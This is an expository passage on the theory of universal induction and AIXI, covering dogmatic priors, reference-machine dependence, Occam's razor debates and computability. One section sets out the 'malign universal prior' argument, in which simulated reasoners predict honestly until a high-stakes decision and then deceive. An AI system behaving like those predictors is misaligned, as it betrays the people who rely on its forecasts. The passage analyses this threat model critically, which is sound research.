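1. The mixture $\xi'$ is universal. A prior only has to give every environment in the class some positive weight, and here each one keeps at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the weight it had in $\xi$. The environment $\nu$ is itself in the class, because a program can compare the agent's actions with those of $\pi$.
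2. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts of the mixture give the same probability to everything it observes. Bayes' rule shifts weight only between hypotheses that disagree about the evidence, so after a million steps $\nu$ still has the weight $1-\varepsilon$.
3. Following $\pi$ has the same value in both parts, so its value in $\xi'$ is what the ordinary mixture expects from it, $V_\xi^\pi$. Deviating brings nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$.

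After any history $h_{<t}$ in which the agent has followed $\pi$, this gives

$$V_{\xi'}(\text{follow }\pi)\ \ge\ V_\xi^\pi(h_{<t}),\qquad V_{\xi'}(\text{deviate})\ \le\ (1-\varepsilon)\cdot 0+\varepsilon\cdot 1=\varepsilon .$$

Whenever the expected future reward from following $\pi$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ under the ordinary mixture, the action $\pi$ prescribes is the only optimal one. The agent may deviate from $\pi$ only when this expected reward is so low that it has almost nothing to lose.

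Suppose the policy is "always pull the left lever", which gives a reward of 0.5 each time, while the right lever actually gives 1, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. The agent expects a value of at most 0.001 from pulling the right lever, so it never does. A patient AIXI with an ordinary prior might have tried the right lever, because it would have lost only one reward if the pull was disappointing. The agent here expects to lose all its future rewards if it deviates from the policy, so trying the right lever never seems worthwhile, however long its horizon.

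Leike and Hutter also apply the prior to prediction. An agent earns 1 for each bit it guesses correctly and 0 for each mistake, and the policy $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. If the sequence is all ones, for example, $\pi$ could guess 1 at every third step and 0 at the others. Over 300 bits, an AIXI that is dogmatic about $\pi$ earns 100, while random guessing earns about 150. The agent's forecasts are still excellent. At the steps where $\pi$ guesses 0, the agent comes to expect, correctly, that this guess will earn nothing, but it also expects a guess of 1 to end all reward forever.

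An agent that cares only about the next reward does learn to predict in this setting. At the steps where $\pi$ is wrong, the agent expects almost no reward from obeying it, so the threat does not deter the agent from disobeying. With longer horizons, a dogmatic prior can trap AIXI at any lever, or in any loop of actions, that keeps giving some reward. The same is true of other Bayesian agents, unless their horizon keeps growing and their hypotheses include only environments in which they can recover from any mistake.

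### The price in bits

One machine with a dogmatic prior starts by reading the first ten bits of its program. If all ten are 0, it runs the rest of the program on $U$ unchanged. Otherwise it also runs the rest on $U$, but switches to zero reward as soon as the agent departs from $\pi$. Ten random bits are all 0 with probability $\tfrac1{1024}$, so $\varepsilon$ is about 0.001.

To imitate $U$, this machine needs a translator of only ten bits. Leike and Hutter give the general length as $-\log_2\varepsilon$, rounded up. To imitate the new machine, $U$ needs a description of it, which consists mainly of $U$ itself, the policy $\pi$ and the number $\varepsilon$, and is short if $\pi$ is simple. A ten-bit translator would add at most ten errors to a predictor's guaranteed limit, however long the sequence, but the same ten bits can determine an agent's behaviour for its whole lifetime.

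### Scores near zero and near the maximum

These priors affect the Legg-Hutter score in two places, since both AIXI and the scale depend on a reference machine. AIXI is guaranteed the top score only if both use the same machine. Leike and Hutter's version of $\Upsilon$ discounts rewards instead of limiting their total, so rewards after some step $k$ hardly affect the score. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, a dogmatic AIXI follows $\pi$ for the first $k$ steps in every environment, so its value is always arbitrarily close to that of $\pi$.

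Some versions of AIXI therefore score close to the minimum. An agent that minimises expected reward gets the lowest score, and computable policies can come arbitrarily close to it. An AIXI that is dogmatic about such a policy scores almost as low on the original scale.

One can also keep AIXI the same and change the weights that the intelligence measure gives to environments. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and 1 forever otherwise. Suppose also that this environment has a weight of 0.999 and the remaining 0.001 is divided among all environments in the usual proportions. AIXI and any other agent certain to begin with the same action then score at most 0.001, while any agent certain to begin with a different action scores at least 0.999.

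Any computable policy $\pi$ scores close to the maximum on some universal computer. An AIXI that is dogmatic about $\pi$ has the highest score on its own universal computer, and $\pi$ behaves almost identically, so $\pi$ scores almost as high. Leike and Hutter point out that this applies to the policy of doing nothing.

Changing the universal machine can also reverse the ranking of any two deterministic agents that choose different actions after the same history. One environment can lead both agents to that point and then reward only the first, while another rewards only the second. The first agent ranks higher on a machine that gives enough weight to the first environment, and the second agent ranks higher on a machine that gives enough weight to the other.

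This result does not strictly refute what Legg and Hutter expected in 2007, which concerned changes between *simple* reference machines, but it shows that their expectation cannot follow from universality alone. Whether the result contradicts their expectation depends largely on what "simple" means, because the machine that enforces doing nothing adds only a few instructions to an ordinary one.

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) argues that any claim about the performance of software alone is subjective, because performance also depends on the interpreter that connects the software to the world. It compares the mistake to Descartes's separation of mind and body. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) cites the dependence of $\Upsilon$ on the choice of universal computer as one reason to compare agents differently. It also expresses doubt that anyone will prove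 interesting general properties of $\Upsilon$, since a theorem would either rest on the particular choices in the definition or be too general to say much.

### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This property does not involve weights, so it holds for any choice of universal machine. But Leike and Hutter gave a short proof that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

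Suppose a rival does at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. Then there is a shortest history after which the two choose different actions and the rival goes on to do better. What Leike and Hutter call a "buddy environment" for $\pi$ reproduces the observations and rewards of that history. It then gives reward 1 forever if the next action is the one $\pi$ would choose, and reward 0 forever otherwise. In this environment $\pi$ does better than the rival, which contradicts the assumption.

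The buddy environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program has to store only one finite history and one action. Leike later extended the proof to stochastic policies by rewarding an action that $\pi$ takes with higher probability than the rival does. Even a policy that does nothing or tries to fail is therefore Pareto optimal, so Hutter's theorem, though true, gives no reason to prefer AIXI.

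The other guarantees were already in doubt. Whether AIXI earns the highest average reward depends on the machine, and Orseau had shown that AIXI does not always learn to act optimally. Hutter had written in 2005, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal." Leike wrote in his thesis, which Hutter supervised, that their results seriously challenge this claim. Leike and Hutter concluded in 2015 that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine, though it may still serve as a gold standard for AI.

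### Ruling out bad machines

One could respond by excluding dogmatic machines, which requires a test that they fail. Hutter had proposed requiring that the chosen machine have a short translator on some standard reference machine, and one can also require that the standard machine have a short translator on the chosen one. Together these requirements exclude the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because its machine needs about $m$ bits to imitate an ordinary one. They do not reliably exclude the dogmatic prior, whose machine needs ten bits for translation in one direction and few in the other if the policy is simple. A stricter limit would exclude more machines, but Leike and Hutter observe that the rule only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine.

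Leike's thesis gives an example in which the choice of machine matters even though programs need no translation between the two machines. The example uses AIXI*tl*, a computable relative of AIXI that runs only programs it has proved never overstate their own value. Leike alters the reference machine so that it also searches for a contradiction in arithmetic. If it found one, every program would claim a value of 2, when the maximum is 1. Assuming that arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, and the altered machine gives exactly the same outputs as the original. But to verify any program, AIXI*tl* would now have to prove that arithmetic is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem, arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. AIXI*tl* therefore verifies no programs and never acts.

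### The search for a natural machine

Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to avoid choosing a standard machine by comparing how easily all the universal machines can imitate one another. Unnatural machines should be hard to imitate. For example, a machine that prints Shakespeare's plays when its first input bit is 0 can imitate an ordinary machine with one extra bit of input, but the ordinary machine needs the complete plays to imitate it.

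Müller defines a random walk from machine to machine. Once a universal machine has read one bit of input, it treats the rest of the input as some other machine would, so each bit leads from one machine to another. At least one of the two possible bits leads to a machine that is also universal. The walk follows only such bits, and when both qualify, each is chosen with equal probability. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares would be natural weights for averaging the probability of a string over all machines.

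The walk doesn't settle down. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal machines, $M_1, M_2, M_3, \dots$, each a slightly modified copy of the one before. From $M_i$, the next $i$ random bits lead to $M_{i+1}$ with probability $1-2^{-i}$, and otherwise back to a fixed ordinary machine. The chance of moving along the chain forever is at least

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac78\cdot\tfrac{15}{16}\cdots\approx 0.29 .$$

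A walk that reaches $M_1$ therefore has at least a 29% chance of never coming back, which rules out fixed long-run shares.

One could exclude such chains by admitting only some machines, and Müller gives an example of a restricted set in which the shares exist. But a second argument shows that no such set is uniquely natural. Suppose every machine's outputs are renamed by a computable rule, such as exchanging all 0s and 1s. The renamed machines imitate one another exactly as the originals did, so imitation gives no reason to prefer either set. If the set includes all universal machines, every string must have the same probability as each of its possible new names. There are infinitely many possible names, so that probability would have to be zero.

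Müller illustrates the ambiguity with a box of gas. Describing its state as a string requires choosing a data format and whether to list positions or velocities first, and each choice changes the state's complexity. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the choice of machine must fail. The argument proves this only for methods based on imitation, but it gives strong reason to doubt that any other method could succeed, since it would need some basis for preferring one way of naming things.

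Averaging over all universal machines does not remove the arbitrary choice either, because the weights must still be chosen. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that such an average gives the same class of priors as choosing a single machine.

### Learning the machine from experience

Another reply, from Sunehag and Hutter (2014) in *Intelligence as Inference or Forcing Occam on the World*, is to accept that the reference machine is arbitrary and learn one that suits the agent's environment. They treat Occam's razor as an instruction rather than a fact about the world. Since good programs cannot be short on every machine, one should find a machine on which they are short.

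Experience can cure a dogmatic agent if it includes the forbidden actions. If a teacher makes the agent deviate from $\pi$ once and a reward follows, the reward contradicts $\nu$, so the weight of $\nu$ falls to zero and only the ordinary mixture remains. No amount of experience gathered while obeying $\pi$ would have done this. A fixed period of training does not protect against every machine, because another machine could start enforcing its policy only after the training ends. Agents that never entirely stop exploring would escape this delayed enforcement too, but they would also run into any real traps in the world.

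Prior experience and the choice of machine are partly interchangeable. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one minimal machine and keep personal knowledge in a separate store that the machine can consult. It concludes that the choice of minimal machine then matters little, and notes that any finite body of knowledge could instead be built into the machine with the same result. Keeping the two separate makes the assumptions easier to see. However, the proposal is about prediction, where differences between machines eventually stop mattering anyway, and it does not show that the choice of machine would matter as little to an agent's behaviour.

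Researchers have not settled on a remedy. In 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still gave the dogmatic prior as a notable example of how AIXI can fail to converge to optimal behaviour. In their 2026 report for Google DeepMind, Genewein and colleagues note that people often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, but that in practice it may be more than "a theoretical nuisance".

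Genewein and colleagues suggest that the remedy may be to collect as much data as possible "from interesting sources" and train an approximately universal predictor or agent on them. They also see the choice of machine as a way to give our own world more weight. This is a reason to prefer some machines to others, but the resulting score would depend on our world and on what the people collecting the data found interesting.

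## Why should simpler worlds count for more?

Fixing the reference machine gives every environment $\mu$ a complexity $K(\mu)$, and the theory gives that environment the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. AIXI uses this weight as the environment's probability before any evidence arrives, while the Legg-Hutter score uses it as the most an agent can add to its score in that environment. A good reason for one use need not support the other, just as a teacher may give long division half the marks in an exam while thinking that pupils will rarely need it in later life.

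### Arguments for the weight

The mathematical argument for giving simpler worlds more weight starts with infinitely many hypotheses. Only finitely many have programs below any given length, so their complexity has no upper limit. Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so at most a million hypotheses can have a weight of a millionth or more. A similar limit applies to any smaller weight, so weights must shrink towards zero as complexity grows.

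This requirement is weak, because a prior can satisfy it while giving its largest single weight to a hypothesis of 5,000 bits, and 99.9% of the total to hypotheses longer than 1,000 bits. It also doesn't determine how fast the weights decline. Hutter notes that any decreasing function of $K$ could express a preference for simplicity. The halving with each extra bit comes from imagining a computer that takes coin flips as its input.

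Samuel Rathmanner and Hutter defend this picture in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. They combine Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence with Occam's razor, which favors simpler explanations. They also appeal to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to distinguish them. Applying this principle to the machine's input strings yields the universal prior, which gives more weight to short programs.

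For the examiner's marks, Legg and Hutter appeal to existing intelligence tests. A typical question asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, from the rule $2k$, but the polynomial

$$2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$$

also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues with 58. It equals $2k+2(k-1)(k-2)(k-3)(k-4)$, and the added product is zero for the first four values of $k$. Replacing the factor 2 in front of the product with another number can make the sequence continue with anything at all. The test nevertheless counts only 10 as correct. Raven's progressive matrices, a test with sequences of shapes instead of numbers, likewise rewards the simplest pattern that explains the sequence.

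The people who write such questions usually start from a simple rule, so a test-taker who looks for one is making a good guess about the author. That reasoning doesn't apply to nature, which has no such author. Intelligence scores do predict academic performance, which indirectly suggests that the skill is useful beyond the test, but schools also set questions with simple answers.

Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity, not difficulty. An intricate environment that always gives the maximum reward is complex but easy, since even an agent that does nothing succeeds. They still give it a small weight, because Occam's razor concerns how complicated a model of the world is, whether or not the complications affect reward.

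### No Free Lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert and William Macready proved the No Free Lunch theorem, which seems to rule out general intelligence. *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (2019) summarises the theorem as showing that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged uniformly over all possible problems.

For example, if all eight three-bit sequences are equally likely, the bits already seen don't help predict the next one. After 00, the next bit is 0 in one sequence and 1 in the other, and the same is true after 01, 10 and 11. Every predictor therefore gets 1.5 of the three bits right on average, including one that always bets against the obvious pattern.

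Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because it does not weight environments uniformly. They concede that a more general theorem might limit the score of computable agents, though they knew of none. They add that if humans scored above such a limit, this would prove that something in human thinking is uncomputable.

The reply defeats the theorem but does not justify the particular weights. In the three-bit example, extra weight on 000 and 111 favours a predictor that expects repetition, while extra weight on 010 and 101 favours one that expects change. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) answers that intelligence is suited only to problems that arise in worlds with regularities. That seems right, but a world can be regular in many ways, and not every regular world has a short program on a given machine.

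In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) showed that the Legg-Hutter measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of universal machine. A machine like the one that prints Shakespeare's plays from a single bit could give half of all the possible weight to any one environment. Hibbard also adapted the measure to finite state machines, which have a fixed amount of memory, and proved a No Free Lunch result for this version. The published paper, *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2011), contains both results. A test therefore measures a single skill if one environment has too much weight, and may not distinguish between agents at all if the weights are too even.

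There is also a pragmatic case for assuming that the world has regularities. If it has none, every method does equally badly, so we lose little by assuming that it does. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, compares this reasoning to that of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who defended induction by trying to show that it succeeds wherever success is possible. The argument supports looking for patterns, but it doesn't give a reason to favour short programs.

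### Does the theory justify Occam's razor or assume it?

Solomonoff's convergence theorem can look like a proof that simplicity leads to truth. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, sets out this argument in two steps:

1. Solomonoff's predictors have a distinctive preference for simplicity.
2. These predictors are reliable, in the sense that their predictions converge to the true probabilities.

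It seems to follow that predictors with a preference for simplicity are reliable.

Sterkenburg's objection uses the equivalence between the two constructions of the universal prior. Solomonoff's predictors are the same as Bayesian mixtures over all lower semicomputable sources, which Sterkenburg calls "effective". Any Bayesian mixture converges to the truth if it includes the true source. Read this way, the argument shows only that a predictor that assumes an effective source will succeed if the source is effective, and simplicity plays no part in it.

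Suppose a Bayesian divides the weight of every hypothesis shorter than 1,000 bits by a billion and gives the removed weight to longer ones. The predictions still converge, because every hypothesis keeps some positive weight.

A defender can reply that the weights affect how fast the predictor learns. Cutting the weights of simple sources by a factor of a billion, or about $2^{30}$, adds about 30 bits to their error bound and improves the bound for longer ones. So a preference for simplicity speeds up learning if the world is simple and slows it down otherwise. That is a sensible reason to adopt the preference, but it depends on believing that the world is simple, which the theorem does not establish.

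The appeal to indifference is also weaker than it looks. Sterkenburg points out that exactly the same class of universal priors can be defined with a biased coin, such as one that lands on 1 nine times in ten. An input of ten 1s then has probability 0.35 and an input of ten 0s has probability $10^{-10}$, although both are ten bits long. For any universal prior that one machine produces from fair flips, another machine produces the same prior from these biased flips. The same prior can therefore be described with or without a link between an input's length and its probability.

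Sterkenburg (2018) goes further in *Universal prediction* and argues that the idea of simplicity as compressibility is problematic. Any predictor can serve as a compressor, and it assigns higher probability to the data that its own code makes shorter. This is true even of a predictor that gives 58 as the most likely number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The advice to prefer compressible data therefore rules out nothing until someone chooses the code.

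Even where simplicity and probability go together, the connection can be loose. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) studied systems less powerful than a universal computer, including a finite state transducer, a machine with limited memory that turns one string into another. Some simple patterns were rare outputs. When patterns were sampled uniformly, predicting their probability from their complexity was only 63% accurate for the transducer. The paper concludes that Occam's razor remains valid in such systems but that the case for simpler hypotheses is "somewhat weakened".

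### When evidence does not settle the matter

The usual answer to doubts about a prior is that evidence will eventually outweigh it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that this answer conflicts with another that the theory's defenders need.

Neth's example is a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if someone has already observed it and it is green, or if nobody has yet observed it and it is blue. All the emeralds seen so far are both green and grue, but the next one should be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue. Green seems simpler, but the program for grue is shorter on a machine that has grue as a basic term. Defenders reply that the universal priors of different machines almost surely converge to the same predictions as data accumulate. They answer the separate complaint that nobody can compute these priors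 by saying that computable approximations exist.

According to Neth, one cannot rely on both replies, because the approximations need not converge. In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed how to construct, for every computable prior $p$, a sequence that $p$ never learns to predict. As with the sequence that defeats $M$, each next symbol is one that $p$ considers no more likely than the other. A program can print this sequence because $p$ is computable, yet $p$ gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero.

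Two approximations can have different blind spots. The endless sequence of 0s is a blind spot for the fair-coin prior, but another computable prior might give it a probability of 1. After a million 0s, the fair-coin prior still gives the next 0 a probability of one half, while the other prior gives it a probability of 1. Neth also cites Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart's theorem that if one prior rules out something another allows, the second must give a positive probability to shared evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

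The coin example is deliberately crude, since a fair coin is a poor approximation to Solomonoff induction. Averaging the two priors would give a computable prior that learns the sequence of 0s, but it would fail to learn some other computable sequence. Neth considers admitting only approximations that agree on which sequences are possible, but objects that they would have to exclude some computable sequences in advance, which Solomonoff induction was supposed to avoid.

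Another objection is that someone could adopt the uncomputable prior as their real beliefs and use approximations only as calculating tools. Neth grants that this would escape the dilemma but doubts that any physical agent could do it, because such an agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior. The dilemma shows that the convergence theorem for the ideal priors cannot guarantee that good approximations will agree, even if they do in practice.

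Sometimes even an ideal reasoner cannot settle a question from the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) gives missing data as the main example. In July 2025, only 67.1% of households responded to a major US government survey. Suppose that 60% of respondents to such a survey answer yes to some question. The true figure is 40% if none of the nonrespondents would have said yes, and 73% if all of them would have. A larger survey with the same response rate leaves this range unchanged.

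The simplest hypothesis might be that people who don't respond are like those who do. A Bayesian with a strong preference for simplicity would then estimate 60%, and further responses would never correct that estimate if it was wrong. Solomonoff's theorem does not help, because it applies only to symbols that the predictor eventually sees.

Dominitz and Manski criticise Legg and Hutter for relying on Occam's razor. They call "simplicity" vague and write that they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. In their version of decision theory, one lists the possible states of the world and discards any action if another does at least as well in every state and better in some. No single way of choosing among the remaining actions is best. They recommend weak, credible assumptions, even if these give only a range of answers.

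Legg and Hutter do define simplicity once they have chosen a machine, so the charge of vagueness is unfair to them. Their ideal agent also averages over all hypotheses instead of committing to one. But an average still turns the range from 40% to 73% into a single number, and the weights alone determine where in the range it falls. Dominitz and Manski agree with Sterkenburg on the main point, that nobody has shown simple worlds to be more probable.

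They do accept some practical arguments for simplicity in machine learning. One is that a short program is unlikely to fit a lot of data by luck. There are fewer than $2^{101}$ programs of up to 100 bits. A rule that is wrong a tenth of the time fits 800 independent observations with probability $0.9^{800}$, so the chance that any such rule among these programs fits them all is below one in a million. A short program that fits the data is therefore probably a good one. This argument requires only that the list of rules be limited and fixed in advance, so it would work equally well for any other list of $2^{101}$ rules and does not assume that the world is simple.

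### The least restrictive hypothesis

Michael Timothy Bennett's *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* proposes choosing the weakest hypothesis that fits the evidence, meaning the one that rules out the least, instead of the shortest. The weakest hypothesis need not be the shortest, because a short rule can rule out more than a long one.

Bennett considers an agent that has seen some correct decisions and wants a rule that also covers the larger task they came from. Each further decision a rule permits doubles the number of larger tasks it could cover. If all these tasks are equally likely, the weakest rule, which permits the most decisions, is the most likely to generalise, whatever its length.

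In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023), Bennett tested this on binary addition and multiplication. A program received some of the correct examples and searched for rules that fitted them, choosing either the weakest or the shortest. The weakest rules generalised to the complete task between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest ones.

The experiment is small, and it measures length in its own simple language instead of by Kolmogorov complexity. It also compares the weakest rule with a single shortest rule, while Solomonoff's predictor averages over all rules that fit. The proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely, and a different standard could work better in a world where some tasks are more likely than others. Still, the result shows that the shortest rule does not always generalise best.

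Bennett's larger aim is to escape "computational dualism", the separation of software from the interpreter that connects it to the world. In Bennett's alternative, the agent is part of the environment, and its body determines what distinctions it can make and what actions it can take. The agent states its hypotheses in terms of these distinctions and actions, so its vocabulary depends on physical facts rather than on the choice of a universal machine.

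Intelligence is then the ability to generalise and adapt. The upper limit for a given body is an agent that always chooses the weakest correct hypothesis, and a body with a more suitable vocabulary can raise that limit. Bennett calls this objective superintelligence and concludes that artificial general intelligence will be safer but more limited than theories of disembodied software suggest. For an existing agent, the approach replaces an arbitrary choice with a fact, but ranking two agents with different bodies still requires deciding which tasks count.

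### How much do simple environments decide?

Samuel Alexander complains in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's Legg-Hutter score. A single environment of 101 bits has a weight of only $2^{-101}$, but there are a great many such environments, so their small individual weights don't establish that the simpler ones dominate the score.

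The number of objects with complexity $k$ is about $2^{k-K(k)}$, up to a constant factor. It is smaller than $2^k$ because programs are self-delimiting. Multiplying by the weight of each object gives the total weight at level $k$:

$$2^{k-K(k)}\cdot 2^{-k}=2^{-K(k)} .$$

The factor $2^{-k}$ has cancelled. What remains depends on the complexity of the number $k$, which is small even when $k$ is large. For a typical $k$, it is roughly $\log_2k+2\log_2\log_2k$ bits, so the weight at level $k$ is roughly

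$$\frac{1}{k\,(\log_2k)^2}.$$

If this formula applies to every level from 2 upwards, levels above 100 carry about 10% of the total weight, levels above 10,000 about 5%, and levels above 100 million about 2.6%. Squaring the threshold only halves the weight above it. To cover 99% of the weight, one would have to include environments of more than $10^{20}$ bits.

These figures are only illustrative, because the constant factors depend on the reference machine. If every program on some machine has to begin with the same 200-bit password, no environment has a complexity of 100 bits or less. So the threshold of 100 bits has no special meaning, and Alexander's "almost completely" does not follow from the formula. On every machine, some finite set of environments still carries 99% of the weight, but this set may be extremely large.

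Weight at high complexity need not reward sophisticated abilities, however. Take a simple environment that needs $c$ bits, and let it begin by showing the agent a meaningless string of $n$ random bits. There are $2^n$ such strings, and each typically adds about $n+K(n)$ bits to the program. Together, these environments have a weight of about

$$2^n\cdot2^{-(c+n+K(n))}=2^{-c}\cdot2^{-K(n)} .$$

Padded copies of one simple environment thus make up a roughly constant share of the weight at high levels. An agent that can handle the original and ignore the padding does well in all of them. Alexander's worry may therefore be justified for a different reason. Much of the weight on complex environments could fall on ones that reward the same abilities as simple environments, though nobody has worked out how much.

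Alexander's own proposal is to treat environments as voters. Each votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin. Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that, with finitely many voters, any otherwise fair method of this kind lets one voter dictate the result. If there are infinitely many voters, a free ultrafilter avoids such a dictator. It specifies which sets of environments are large enough to decide the vote, and no finite set qualifies.

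This goes to the opposite extreme. An agent could fail in every environment of up to a million bits and still win the vote, because there are only finitely many of them. The result also depends on which ultrafilter one chooses, and mathematicians have proved that nobody can write one down explicitly. However, the approach lets Alexander prove general theorems. For example, if agent A beats A′ and B beats B′, then an agent that acts as A or B depending on its first observation beats one that chooses between A′ and B′ in the same way.

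### Reasoners inside short programs

A stranger objection concerns what short programs may contain. The AI researcher Paul Christiano set it out in 2016 in *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?*, and people now describe it as the claim that the universal prior is "malign". The objection applies when the prior is used as a set of beliefs. If the prior were used to weight the questions in a test, the same programs would only add some peculiar questions.

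The argument has three premises:

1. The prior ignores running time. A short program can specify simple physical laws and then simulate a universe for billions of years, long enough for intelligent beings to evolve in it.
2. Some of these beings could work out that a simple program reads its output from a particular part of their universe. If they wanted to influence other worlds, they could control that output and aim it at people who make important decisions with the universal prior.
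3. Such programs have at least as much weight as the honest explanation of the data.

The third premise is the surprising one, but an example with invented numbers shows how it could be true. An honest program for the readings of a certain camera needs the laws of physics and instructions for finding that camera in the universe. Suppose the laws take 400 bits and the location 300. The other program also needs 400 bits for its laws, and perhaps 50 to specify where its output appears. It does not have to specify the camera, because the beings inside choose their targets by reasoning about which data matter. If they spread their efforts evenly over $2^{200}$ possible targets, this adds the equivalent of another 200 bits. The total is then 650 bits, compared with 700 for the honest program, so the other program gets $2^{50}$ times as much weight.

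The beings would predict the camera's readings correctly until a decision was important enough, and then give a false prediction that served their aims. Until then, Bayes' rule would not reduce their program's weight relative to the honest program's. The false prediction would eliminate their program, and the usual error bound would still limit the number of wrong predictions. But the bound treats all errors alike, and a single error in an important decision might be enough to achieve the beings' aims.

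One reply is that nobody can do the calculation. The beings would have to guess which reference machine people use and what their data look like, and each wrong guess would waste some of their weight. Different groups might also have opposing goals and partly cancel each other out. These points make the third premise uncertain but don't refute it, because locating one camera in a universe could also take a long description.

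Another reply is to penalise long computations. Simulating the evolution of intelligent life takes an enormous number of steps, so a prior that counted running time would give these programs less weight. It would also penalise an honest program that simulated our own universe from the beginning, though it might favour faster honest models that predict the camera directly. The argument has little force against present prediction methods, which cannot run such long simulations, but it would matter more for a system powerful enough to search through programs of this kind.

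A more philosophical reply accepts the conclusion. If the prior gives most of its weight to worlds in which such beings produce the data, then someone who believes the prior should expect the beings to intervene, and the prediction is not a mistake by that person's own standards. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt that $2^{-K}$ describes their beliefs.

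## What use is a definition that cannot be computed?

The universal prior gives weight to every program, however long it runs, so nobody can compute it exactly. Nobody can compute $K$, AIXI or the Legg-Hutter score exactly either. Some are further from being computable than others, and researchers have designed computable substitutes. They also disagree about whether a definition of intelligence should ignore how much computation is required.

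### Why no program can compute K

The phrase "the smallest number that cannot be named in fewer than twenty words" has twelve words, so it seems to name a number that it cannot name. In ordinary language this is a puzzle, because "naming" has no precise definition. But if naming a string means printing it with a program, the same reasoning proves that $K$ is not computable.

Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could compute $K(x)$ for every string $x$. A second program could then go through all strings in order of length, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. Such a string exists because there are only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer. The second program consists of the first program, the number one million (about 30 bits) and a search loop of perhaps 1,000 bits, so it is about 11,000 bits long. Yet it prints a string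 that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist. The same argument rules out longer programs if we replace a million with a large enough number $n$, because writing down $n$ takes only slightly more than $\log_2 n$ bits.

A computer can still approach $K(x)$ from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed $x$ so far. This length can only fall, and eventually it reaches $K(x)$. But some shorter programs will still be running, and there is no general way to find out whether one of them will print $x$ later.

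### How far out of reach is AIXI?

A running total approaches $M(x)$ from below, whereas estimates of $K(x)$ approach it from above. A prediction is harder to bound because it is the ratio of two such totals, and that ratio can rise or fall as the totals grow. The estimates still converge to the right value. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, call a quantity limit computable if some program produces an endless series of estimates that converge to it. One can stop such a program at any time and use its latest estimate, but without knowing how accurate it is. Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, since it would otherwise be useless as a guide to practical research.

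Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives two approximation results for AIXI. A program can approach the agent's best expected reward from below, if one leaves out the division by the weight of the history. Another algorithm's outputs eventually converge to AIXI's action, although extremely slowly. People often say that AIXI can be approximated from below, but "from below" can apply only to the reward, because an action is not a number.

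The claim about actions fails when there is a tie. Suppose the estimates for the left and right levers both rise towards 0.5. Which estimate is higher may keep changing forever, and no finite computation can establish that the two values are equal. If one lever is strictly better, its estimate eventually stays higher and the algorithm settles on it. So Hutter's statement holds wherever AIXI has a single best action.

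Leike and Hutter found a second obstacle in the original definition of AIXI with an infinite horizon. That definition counts rewards only in histories that continue forever, but an environment modelled by a semimeasure may end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 followed by zeros forever. Under the original definition, AIXI chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter's corrected definition counts every reward the agent receives, so AIXI chooses the first.

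The correction also makes the agent easier to approximate. Under the original definition, for some reference machines, no agent that comes close to AIXI's value is limit computable. Under the corrected definition, for every reference machine and any margin $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a limit-computable agent whose value stays within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. The margin can also shrink to zero over time.

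| Object | The most a program can do |
|---|---|
| $K(x)$ | Approach it from above |
| $M(x)$ | Approach it from below |
| The prediction $M(y\mid x)$ | Converge to it, from either side |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, original definition | On some reference machines, not even converge |
| An agent within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, corrected definition | Converge to its actions |

Exact AIXI is not computable on any reference machine. If it were, a computable environment could contain a copy of AIXI and reward the agent only once its actions differ from the copy's. As in Orseau's proof, this environment would never lose its initial weight, so acting differently would eventually look better than continuing without reward. AIXI would then depart from its own policy, a contradiction.

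### Charging for time

Leonid Levin made complexity computable by adding a charge for running time:

$$Kt(x)=\min_p\{\ell(p)+\log_2 t(p,x)\},$$

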